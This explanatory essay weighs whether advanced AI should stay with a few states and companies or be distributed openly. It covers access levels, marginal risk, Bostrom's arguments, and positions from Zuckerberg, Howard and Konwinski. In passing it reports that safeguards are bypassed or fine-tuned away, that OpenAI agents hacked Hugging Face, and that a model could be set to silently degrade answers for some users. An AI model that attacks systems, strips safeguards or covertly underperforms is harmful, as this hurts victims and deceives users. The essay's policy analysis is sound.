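# Is advanced AI safer in the hands of a few states and companies, or openly distributed?

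## What it means to concentrate or distribute AI capability

The most capable AI systems come from a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese. Researchers, company heads and governments disagree about who else should have such systems. Some hold that the strongest AI should stay with a few governments and large companies, because wide access would give criminals and hostile states dangerous abilities. Others worry more that anyone with a monopoly on the technology could use it against everyone else, so they would rather distribute it openly. A third group wants wide use under enforceable conditions.

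Many people in this debate have money at stake. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the public dispute as one between Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models, and Dario Amodei, who favours more caution. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI models run on, and Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells access to its models without releasing their weights.

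### Using, holding and building a model

"Access to AI" can mean being allowed to use a model, having a copy of it, or being able to make a new one. An AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it responds. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about three trillion weights.

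Using a model only requires sending it requests and reading the replies. Holding a model means having a copy of its weights, which allows the holder to run and alter it. Building a model means training it from the start, which takes data, specialist staff and a great deal of compute, the chips and data centres that do the calculation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

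Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT without holding its weights. Someone who downloads a model can fine-tune it (train it a little further on chosen examples) but may be unable to build its successor. Even running a large model takes hardware that few people own. In *The state of open source AI* (2026), Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, compared models by the hardware they need. The best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top score on a leading index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored twenty-three points below it.

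Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Publishing the model's weights lets other companies run it on their own hardware, which gives Moonshot a commercial reason to do so.

Spreading AI might mean cheap subscriptions, free downloads or public data centres. Restricting it might mean screening customers, forbidding the release of model weights or limiting who may train large models. An argument for one of these policies often doesn't support the others.

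### The steps of access

Developers can share a model to different degrees, and the degree affects how well they can still monitor and limit its use, patch faults and withdraw it.

A model is most closed when its developer uses it internally but has not released it. The developer can watch every use and switch the model off at will. Outsiders cannot misuse the model unless they steal it, but they also cannot test it or benefit from it, and may not know it exists.

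With vetted access, the developer lets only approved users use a model's riskier abilities. Anthropic's two most capable products, Fable and Mythos, are the same underlying model, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. (Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as trained refusals, filters and account bans.) Organisations that want Mythos for security work or biomedical research must apply through a verification programme. The developer knows who these users are and can end any one user's access.

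Anyone who signs up can use a public service through a website, an app or an interface that lets other software send requests. The model still runs on machines that the developer controls, so the developer can screen requests, close accounts, correct a fault for every user at once, or shut the service down. When Anthropic launched an earlier version of Fable in June 2026, it sent queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, as it described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recalled in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024) that Microsoft quickly fixed a fault in its image generator after people had used it to make fake nude pictures of the singer Taylor Swift.

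Vetted access and public service are both forms of controlled access, in which the holder grants use on conditions and can revoke it. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights, whichever of these forms of access the developer offers. However, Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the service, which can weaken its safeguards.

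The largest change comes when a developer publishes the weights, which makes the model an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the main boundary on the whole scale at this point. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, examined what the developer gives up:

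- **Monitoring.** People can run the model on their own computers, where the developer sees nothing. Companies that host open models for others know which models their customers run, and a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with them.
- **Limits.** Users can fine-tune the safeguards away. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but malicious users can ignore it. Meta meant its first Llama model, in early 2023, for approved researchers only, and copies were soon circulating on the internet.
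- **Patches.** The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.
- **Withdrawal.** Hosting sites can delete their copies, which puts off casual users. Copies that people have already saved or passed on remain.

Developers' loss of control over open-weight models can also benefit everyone else. A hospital can run such a model without sending patient records to another company, and a researcher can keep studying a version after its developer has retired it.

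Many people call any model with downloadable weights "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, also requires the training code and enough detail about the data for others to build a substantially similar system. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none provided the required detail about their data. A public consortium in Switzerland, however, has released a model with its weights, data and training code.

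A developer that goes from open weights to full open source gives up little further control over the model, since the weights are already public. It mostly gives away knowledge of how to build such a model, which is most useful to people who can also pay for compute.

The developer chooses each of these steps, but a thief could copy a closed model's weights and remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of such theft up to December 2025, though they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers.

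### Why general ability is dual-use

A technology is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Most tools are dual-use to some degree, but general-purpose AI is unusually so because its value lies in abilities that carry over from one task to another. A model that can read a large program, work out where it will fail and test the idea can help the program's owner repair the flaw or help an intruder exploit it, by nearly the same steps. In biology, knowing why an experiment failed is useful to both a vaccine laboratory and someone trying to grow a pathogen. Zhang observes that the skills in biology, chemistry and code that make frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) valuable also seem to make them dangerous.

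This makes it hard to remove a model's dangerous capabilities and keep its useful ones. Developers can leave hazardous material out of the training data, and Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that this resists later tampering about ten times better than defences added after training. It may also remove some useful knowledge. Filters on requests can block defenders as well as attackers, because both may type the same words. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards on Fable 5 would sometimes catch harmless requests. They took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though that average is weak evidence of how often they hindered security specialists. In July 2026 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to *Media Monitor*, Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the attack because its questions set off the closed models' security filters.

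Vetted access is one response: if the request does not show whether the purpose is harmful, the developer can check who is asking.

### Marginal risk

That a model could help someone do harm does not settle whether releasing it makes the world more dangerous. The person might have found the same help in a library, through a search engine or from another model. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already pose. In Stanford CRFM's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a web summary of their 2024 paper, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it. Take spear-phishing, the sending of deceptive emails tailored to one victim:

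1. Identify the threat. The analyst states how the attack would work, who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone fraudster and a state intelligence service call for separate answers.
2. Establish the existing risk. Criminals sent such emails long before open models existed, and the analyst needs to know how much harm they did.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
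4. Look for evidence of what open models add. Do they make the emails cheaper or more convincing, and do those emails still get past the defences?
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk. Open models may themselves help to build better detectors.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve or how quickly attackers will adapt.

The team applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from biological weapons to voice-cloning scams, and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. Missing evidence of added risk also does not show that the risk is low. Some of the 25 authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which release, host or promote open models. The studies also concerned models far weaker than those of 2026, so the method is now more useful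 than any conclusion reached with it.

How much capability an open release adds depends on which models are already openly available. Zhang describes tests that OpenAI ran before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but existing open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The release therefore added little on this test, though it would have added a good deal if only closed models had had such knowledge.

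The main weakness of marginal risk as a rule for policy is that it can miss small increases that build up over successive releases, a problem Bengio and colleagues warn about. Suppose each of ten successive models raises the yearly chance of some disaster by one percentage point. A regulator who compares each model only with its predecessor may approve all ten, raising the chance by ten points without anyone having decided to accept that total. Fixing the baseline at an earlier date would reveal the build-up, but it would also attribute to the newest model risks that refusing its release could no longer prevent.

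### From OpenAI's promise to the present

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to share its work for the benefit of humanity. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the danger of misuse, then released larger versions in stages until the full model came out that November. It did not release the weights of the next model, GPT-3. Meta became more open in 2023, offering Llama 2 as a free download after its first Llama model leaked. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. That August, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

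In December 2026, the leading closed models belong to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among publicly available models on 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models, about three months behind on Raschka's measure, and Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models. The order changes quickly. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on a widely used index, and Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier before. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five days later.

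Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, from companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Z.ai. They also have many users outside China. Mozilla looked at August 2026 traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, and found that eight of the ten most used models had open weights. Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they reflect software developers' choices more than the public's.

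Such rankings cover only released models. The leading laboratories have stronger internal models, and Raschka cautions that they may have reached the scores he compares before the release dates.

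## The case for keeping the strongest AI in few hands

People who want to keep the strongest AI in few hands worry about how much harm one person could do with it. If a model could help its user make a weapon that kills millions, one malicious person among everyone with a copy would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody could recall the copies afterwards.

Many who make this case don't want to restrict all AI. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that openly releasing very powerful models indefinitely could make the world unstable. In the same testimony, published on openparliament.ca, he said developers should open-source every model that doesn't carry such risks.

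### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck because he sees no sign of particularly careful policy.

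Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. A government could have banned nuclear physics or confiscated batteries, but scientists elsewhere would have rediscovered the method and some people would have hidden their batteries. He expects that extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

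The hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

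- **Limited policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing illegal acts, even acts that almost everyone condemns.
- **Limited global governance.** States have no dependable way to solve shared problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states pursue money, power or status, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

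He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residual and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion, that would be over eight thousand people.

Bostrom argues that halting technological development everywhere is unrealistic and would itself be a disaster, though governments could slow the most dangerous research and speed up protective technologies. He also argues that changing people's motives would help little, because a single remaining attacker might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%.

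The other two remedies are preventive policing and global governance. The policing would have to catch anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction. Global governance would have to make every state police its own people in this way, and also stop states from using weapons of mass destruction on each other. To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output.

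Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, and he does not recommend building a system of mass surveillance or a world government. He warns that mass surveillance could protect despots and that a captured world government might end political progress. He also suggests narrower steps, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. Companies that offer closed AI models work in much the same way.

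Supporters of restricting AI rely on the part of Bostrom's theory in which destruction becomes easy for individuals. Bostrom also describes a danger that can arise with only a few powerful states, if each has a strong incentive to strike first, and he lists artificial intelligence as a possible black ball in his discussion of this second danger. Keeping AI in few hands would not remove the danger between states, and might make it worse if those holding the AI were rivals.

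### The unilateralist's curse

Distributing strong AI widely can be dangerous even if everyone who holds it means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) examined groups of well-meaning people in which any member can act without the others' consent. Suppose several laboratories each hold a similar model and must decide whether to publish its weights. Each estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, and some estimates will be too high and others too low. If publication would in fact be harmful, a single laboratory with too hopeful an estimate can cause that harm, even if all the others decide against publishing.

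In one mathematical model, unselfish and unbiased agents each estimate an action's true value, V, with an independent random error. An agent acts if its estimate is above zero. When V is negative, each agent has some chance p of wrongly judging it positive, so the chance that at least one of N agents acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent acts mistakenly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so rises to about 50% with four agents and about 97% with twenty.

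Real cases are harder to judge. In 1859 an Australian landowner, Thomas Austin, released a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and his co-authors consider releasing the rabbits a clear mistake but don't decide whether publishing the mechanism was one.

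Reducing the number of holders is one way to avoid the unilateralist's curse. The agents could also pool their evidence, vote and accept the result, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally common, two agents should each act only when their estimate of the action's value exceeds 0.54, and four only when it exceeds 1. In 1974, American microbiologists paused work on recombinant DNA until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the next year. A handful of AI laboratories might show similar restraint, but millions of people who have downloaded a model cannot coordinate in this way.

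The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If each of several governments can veto a release, the one most pessimistic about it decides, and the group will block too many beneficial releases.

The strongest historical objection is that some people were right to act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone in general. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past defiance may have done good by offsetting too much deference to authority. They also note that the problem is worse when an action is irreversible, as publishing a model's weights is.

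### Working out the risk from many holders

The same formula can give a rough estimate of the risk of deliberate misuse. Suppose each of N holders has a chance p of misusing a capability in a given year. If the holders act independently, the chance that none misuses it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Holders | Chance that each misuses it in a year | Chance of at least one misuse in a year | Chance in ten years |
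|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 64% |

Each of the five holders is 200,000 times as likely to misuse the capability as each of the ten million, but the larger group is still far more likely to produce a misuse in any one year. To match it, each of the five would need a yearly chance of misuse of about 18%. Over a decade, though, the five are also more likely than not to produce at least one misuse, so limiting the number of holders may only delay misuse.

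The calculation assumes that every misuse is equally harmful. On these figures, the expected rate is one misuse a year from the ten million and one every ten years from the five. If the five are governments or giant companies, and a typical misuse by one of them does more than ten times as much damage, the smaller group does more harm on average.

The calculation also leaves out defence. If defences stopped 99% of attempts, the yearly chance of at least one successful misuse among the ten million would fall from 63% to about 1%. How much wide access strengthens defenders depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether a capability available to both sides helps attackers or defenders more. This balance differs between fields such as computer security and biology.

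Misuse of AI tends to cluster, because one widely reported attack can inspire imitators and one state's aggression can provoke another's. For the same average rate of misuse, clustering makes a year without any misuse more likely, but it also makes the bad years worse.

Neither the formula nor the vulnerable world hypothesis therefore justifies restricting a particular model without evidence about particular dangers. But both show that even a tiny rate of malice is dangerous when a very large number of people have something that one person can use to kill millions.

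### Who would hold it

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a non-proliferation policy to keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and rogue states. They want governments to treat the ingredients of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, much as they treat materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track advanced chips, protect model weights from thieves and require safeguards against malicious use. At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers and worked for the US military.

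*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) would leave the strongest AI with a few powerful states rather than one. It argues that states would see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to their survival, whether the rival controlled the AI or lost control of it, and might threaten to sabotage the project. The powerful states would therefore deter one another, while cooperating to keep everyone else from getting the strongest AI.

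The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* gives a reason for governments to start restricting AI development early. As training methods improve, building a model with a given ability gets cheaper, so governments must prevent more and more people from building one. Waiting therefore makes enforcement more intrusive and less effective. The post also argues that defenders must prepare for every kind of attack because an attacker can concentrate on the weakest point. It predicts that the United States and China will nationalise their leading laboratories and then restrict everyone else, while still letting the public use AI with the dangerous abilities removed.

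Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted an AI project led by the US government. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his long June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and democracies would form a coalition around the project. According to a summary by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he expected this in 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner argued that a start-up could not withstand all-out espionage and that private executives should not command a technology of such military importance. He had just founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all intellectual work.

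Aschenbrenner presented the project mainly as a forecast, and *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* quotes him calling his main claim "descriptive". That reply accepts many of his premises about AI progress but denies that a state takeover must follow. In December 2026 the leading American models still came from separate companies. Aschenbrenner answered fears that the government would abuse its position by saying that "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years" (quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). That record is real, but throughout those years the government needed the cooperation of human soldiers and officials, and AI might remove that obstacle to a coup.

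Others have turned the forecast into a recommendation. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally called for a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The same report asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report* noted the absence of a confirmed public theft, but this does not refute the claim, since skilled spies would try to leave no trace. Supporters of such a project still need to consider how its designers would make it safe. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) identifies seven safety features for a project under direct US government control.

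### The trade-offs of a single Western project

Restricting access can reduce one danger while increasing another. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) makes this general point about control and distribution. The most detailed analysis of this trade-off for a merged project is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It compares one project with several on three counts.

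Competing companies have reasons to hurry and neglect safety, and merging the Western developers would remove most of that pressure among them. Pooling their chips might also give the United States a longer lead over China, which it could use to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Bureaucracy could also slow the merged project. Competition has some safety benefits too, since companies scrutinise each other's systems and want to look responsible. Regulators might be able to limit the race while keeping those benefits.

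A single project to build the strongest AI would have fewer security systems to defend and more government help defending them. It would also be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. The government could also provide or require strong security at separate companies. Forethought thinks merging projects would probably stop less capable thieves from stealing model weights but might not stop China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive.

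Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. The project would face no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct, and it would have less reason to sell its best models to the public. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Congress could require it to share models with other companies and submit to outside oversight, but those requirements would last only as long as someone could enforce them, and the project wouldn't face the market pressure that forces competing companies to sell good products to survive.

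Forethought concluded that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stressed that it was very unsure. It put the chance of catastrophe from AI with harmful aims of its own below 10%, and said that readers who rated that danger or the spread of world-ending weapons much higher might reach the opposite conclusion. It also thought that how well a project was run mattered more than how many projects there were. One design it liked would let a central body train and test the base models, but require it to share near-frontier versions with companies that would adapt and sell them.

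### Would wide distribution require universal surveillance?

A 2026 forum essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, argues that distributing artificial superintelligence (ASI) would not prevent a concentration of power. The essay is about future systems that obey their users and can invent weapons or build still more capable AI. Its author thinks spreading today's open-weight models probably makes the world safer.

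The essay argues that if most people had such a system, some would use it to make terrible weapons. Nobody could prepare a defence against every weapon it might invent, so society would have to monitor computers and manufacturing equipment to stop people before they built one. As this equipment became smaller and more scattered, the monitoring would have to become more detailed, until it amounted to a panopticon. Whoever ran it would hold the ultimate power that wide distribution was supposed to prevent.

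The author concludes that it may be safest for very few people, or even one person, to control superintelligence. This also assumes that the holder would treat everyone else well. The author argues that rulers have mostly been cruel because they feared rivals or wanted other people's labour and land, and that a completely secure ruler with a superintelligent servant would have neither motive. The author puts the chance of a good outcome at 90–99%, but admits that this is a guess and that no ruler has ever been that secure. A commenter objected that someone who will hurt others for profit or pleasure is already a bad person to put in charge.

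The power to watch people can also be separate from the power to rule them, though the surveillance argument treats the two as the same. International inspectors, for example, check nuclear sites without owning nuclear weapons. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must agree before the surveillance can operate and each official sees only the information a task requires. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice. The forum essay accepts that a panopticon might work in some similar way. Universal surveillance would still intrude on everyone's life, but it would not automatically give one person or government control over the strongest AI.

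If inspectors find a violation, someone has to stop the violator, who may have a very powerful AI. That could take a stronger AI. Several governments could share authority over the stronger system, but the arrangement would have to survive their disputes.

A monopoly would need surveillance too, because the holder must keep everyone else from building a rival system. The post that predicts joint American and Chinese control says the two governments would have to keep policing the rest of the world. At first, while leading models were still expensive to develop, they could focus on large data centres and advanced chips, whereas under open distribution they would have to watch anyone able to run a copy. As training became cheaper, more people could build such a model, and the two governments would have to watch them as well.

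## The case for open distribution

Supporters of open distribution don't trust any government or company to use a monopoly on strong AI well for long. They would rather as many people as possible had AI of similar strength, so that nobody can dominate the rest.

Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and controls Meta, argued for open distribution on 10 August 2026 in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. Other supporters have different concerns, such as the power of licensing boards or the safety of dissidents. Some of their arguments require open weights, while others require only that everyone can use a strong model cheaply.

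### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Many developers hope to align a superintelligence, which means making it reliably pursue good ends. Zuckerberg thinks no single superintelligence can be good to everyone, because people have different values and opposing interests, and one system would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. He also doesn't want a small group of experts to choose those values, because he thinks people should decide for themselves what makes a good life.

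Democracies handle such conflicts by letting people and institutions with competing interests check one another. Zuckerberg wants to extend those checks to AI by giving everyone a superintelligence that serves its user's goals. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, even if they cited safety. He also expects AI systems to check one another if there are many of them.

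Conflicting values don't by themselves rule out central control. Almost everyone opposes mass murder, so a government could restrict the means of committing it without deciding what makes a good life. Zuckerberg's case therefore depends mainly on whether competing users really would restrain each other, which he illustrates with three thought experiments:

- **The lawyer.** If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford better lawyers.
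- **Cybersecurity.** A single holder of a superintelligence skilled in hacking could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair the flaws in all their systems.
- **Business.** One company with superintelligence would outcompete all the others. If every company had it, the economy would be more dynamic than it is now.

The lawyer example works because courts have judges and rules that both sides must obey. It also assumes that the two lawyers are about equally good. Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and sell more computing power at prices set by auction. A company that can buy a thousand times as much computing power as its opponent might still have a much better lawyer.

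Equal tools do not guarantee an equal contest between attackers and defenders in computer security, because an attacker may need only one flaw that the owner has not yet repaired. Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more compute than criminals, and sometimes more advanced models. He says society must always give more power to those who keep bad actors in check. But he also wants the balance of power to favour individuals over institutions, and a police force strong enough to overpower any criminal could also be used against protesters. He promises AI agents with a private mode that even Meta cannot read, but his essay doesn't resolve the conflict between these two aims.

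He is more cautious about biological weapons, where he favours controls on physical materials, and he concedes that a self-improving AI might outgrow all its rivals.

None of the three thought experiments requires open weights. A closed model that everyone could afford would give each litigant a lawyer and each business an assistant. But users would depend on a company whose power their AI was supposed to help them check.

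### Early access for the government

Zuckerberg proposes that frontier laboratories provide the US government with checkpoints of new models (copies of the weights saved partway through training) and engineers who can help use them. The government could then find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the finished models are released. He prefers this to a fixed review period because he thinks delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign developers take the lead. He accepts that taking longer might be safer if the American lead grew to more than a few months.

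The plan would give defenders a head start without denying the public anything. It would work only if the repairs were finished before training ended, and many organisations are slow to update their systems. A checkpoint may also lack abilities that the model gains late in training, so testers could miss some weaknesses that the final version can find.

Early access would also give the government a temporary monopoly. The same checkpoint could help it break into other people's systems, and Zuckerberg accepts that the government might have "some period of advantage" in using advanced AI. Anyone who fears government power would want to know who supervises the government during that period. Zuckerberg also supports continued export controls on advanced chips, to slow foreign laboratories. His plan would therefore spread the use of American AI around the world while limiting who can build a rival.

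### Meta's interest and its record

Meta makes most of its money from advertising, which Zuckerberg's essay does not mention (PPC Land, *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*). Giving models away therefore costs Meta less than it would cost a company that sells access to them, as Zuckerberg said in 2024, according to *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025). Free models also make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to charge for theirs. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggested that Meta might be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those two companies' systems.

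Meta's position has also shifted. In 2024 Zuckerberg called open source necessary for a positive AI future. A year later, he wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The August 2026 essay promised to resume releasing "some" open models, and Meta said at the time that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

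Meta already had a better model when it published those weights in October. It launched Muse Wonder on 12 October and offers it through its own service (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later, it released the weights for Muse Spark Open (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). People can run Muse Spark Open at home on two top-end Apple desktop computers, and its licence sets some limits on commercial use.

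Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote the non-proliferation proposal *Superintelligence Strategy*, said that the company usually doesn't open-source its most powerful models, for reasons of both safety and capability (Yicai, *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源*, 2026). *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) contrasted this approach with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their strongest models secret. Meta does sell access to its best model, Muse Wonder, so its policy in practice is wide access to that model and open weights for the next best.

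Zuckerberg's commercial motive is a reason to check how far Meta follows his argument when doing so goes against the company's interests, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. He says that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is released, and he is giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and review each release against them. But he controls the company, so those directors ultimately depend on him.

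### The full model and the restricted service

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded fast.ai, which teaches machine learning and publishes free software for it, made an earlier and more radical case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly licences for their developers. He pointed out that many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

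Howard starts from the fact that general-purpose AI is dual-use. Nobody can build a computer or a pen that cannot help a criminal, and he thinks the same is true of a general-purpose model. If a regulator demands a guarantee of safety, the developer can meet it only by withholding the model itself and offering people a restricted service. People inside the company can still fine-tune the full model, study and change its weights, and use it to build a better one. This difference between insiders and everyone else matters more as AI becomes more powerful.

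He then lists who else would get a full model under a licensing system. Large companies and governments could train their own, for what he put at about $100 million in 2023. Criminals and spies could steal one, or bribe or blackmail an employee. Ambitious people would seek jobs at the laboratories or on the licensing board, which he thinks could become the most powerful body in the world. Licensing would therefore leave the strongest AI with the rich and the ruthless, while people who obeyed the rules could not defend themselves.

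Howard would rather regulate how people use AI. People who do harm with it would be liable for the damage. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and sometimes pass a safety check first. Governments would also secure dangerous equipment such as machines that print DNA. He admits that open source is no "silver bullet" and calls for careful study of its risks.

The gap Howard described is real. Anthropic, for example, decides which organisations may use Mythos, while everyone else gets Fable. His forecasts of how restrictions would fail have been less accurate. He expected thieves to copy closed models easily, but the *International AI Safety Report* found no publicly confirmed case. He also thought volunteers could train large models together on their gaming computers, whereas the leading open-weight models of 2026 come from companies with data centres.

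Howard's argument supports open weights more directly than the other arguments for openness do, because a cheaper subscription would not narrow the gap between insiders and customers. Closing that gap would also take more openness than Meta offers, since insiders keep their advantage if a company opens only its second-best model, though competition from other open developers may shorten that advantage. Howard also assumes that people protecting society would gain at least as much from the full model as people attacking it, and he offers little evidence for this beyond the record of open-source software.

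### Safety as error correction

Andy Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which build products on AI models. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026), he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but argues that restricting research to a few companies makes such dangers harder to manage. He writes that "safety is error correction" and that medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because many capable people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

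Konwinski warns of a "permissioned frontier", where researchers can study the best systems only if a private company lets them. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. He criticizes the policy itself less than Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make.

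Konwinski, who rejects "openness at all costs", proposes a research commons where scientists from universities, companies and public bodies would share frontier-scale compute and work on the most advanced models. Governments and philanthropists would help pay for it. He doesn't expect it to match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but he hopes that having less money would push its researchers towards ideas those laboratories overlook.

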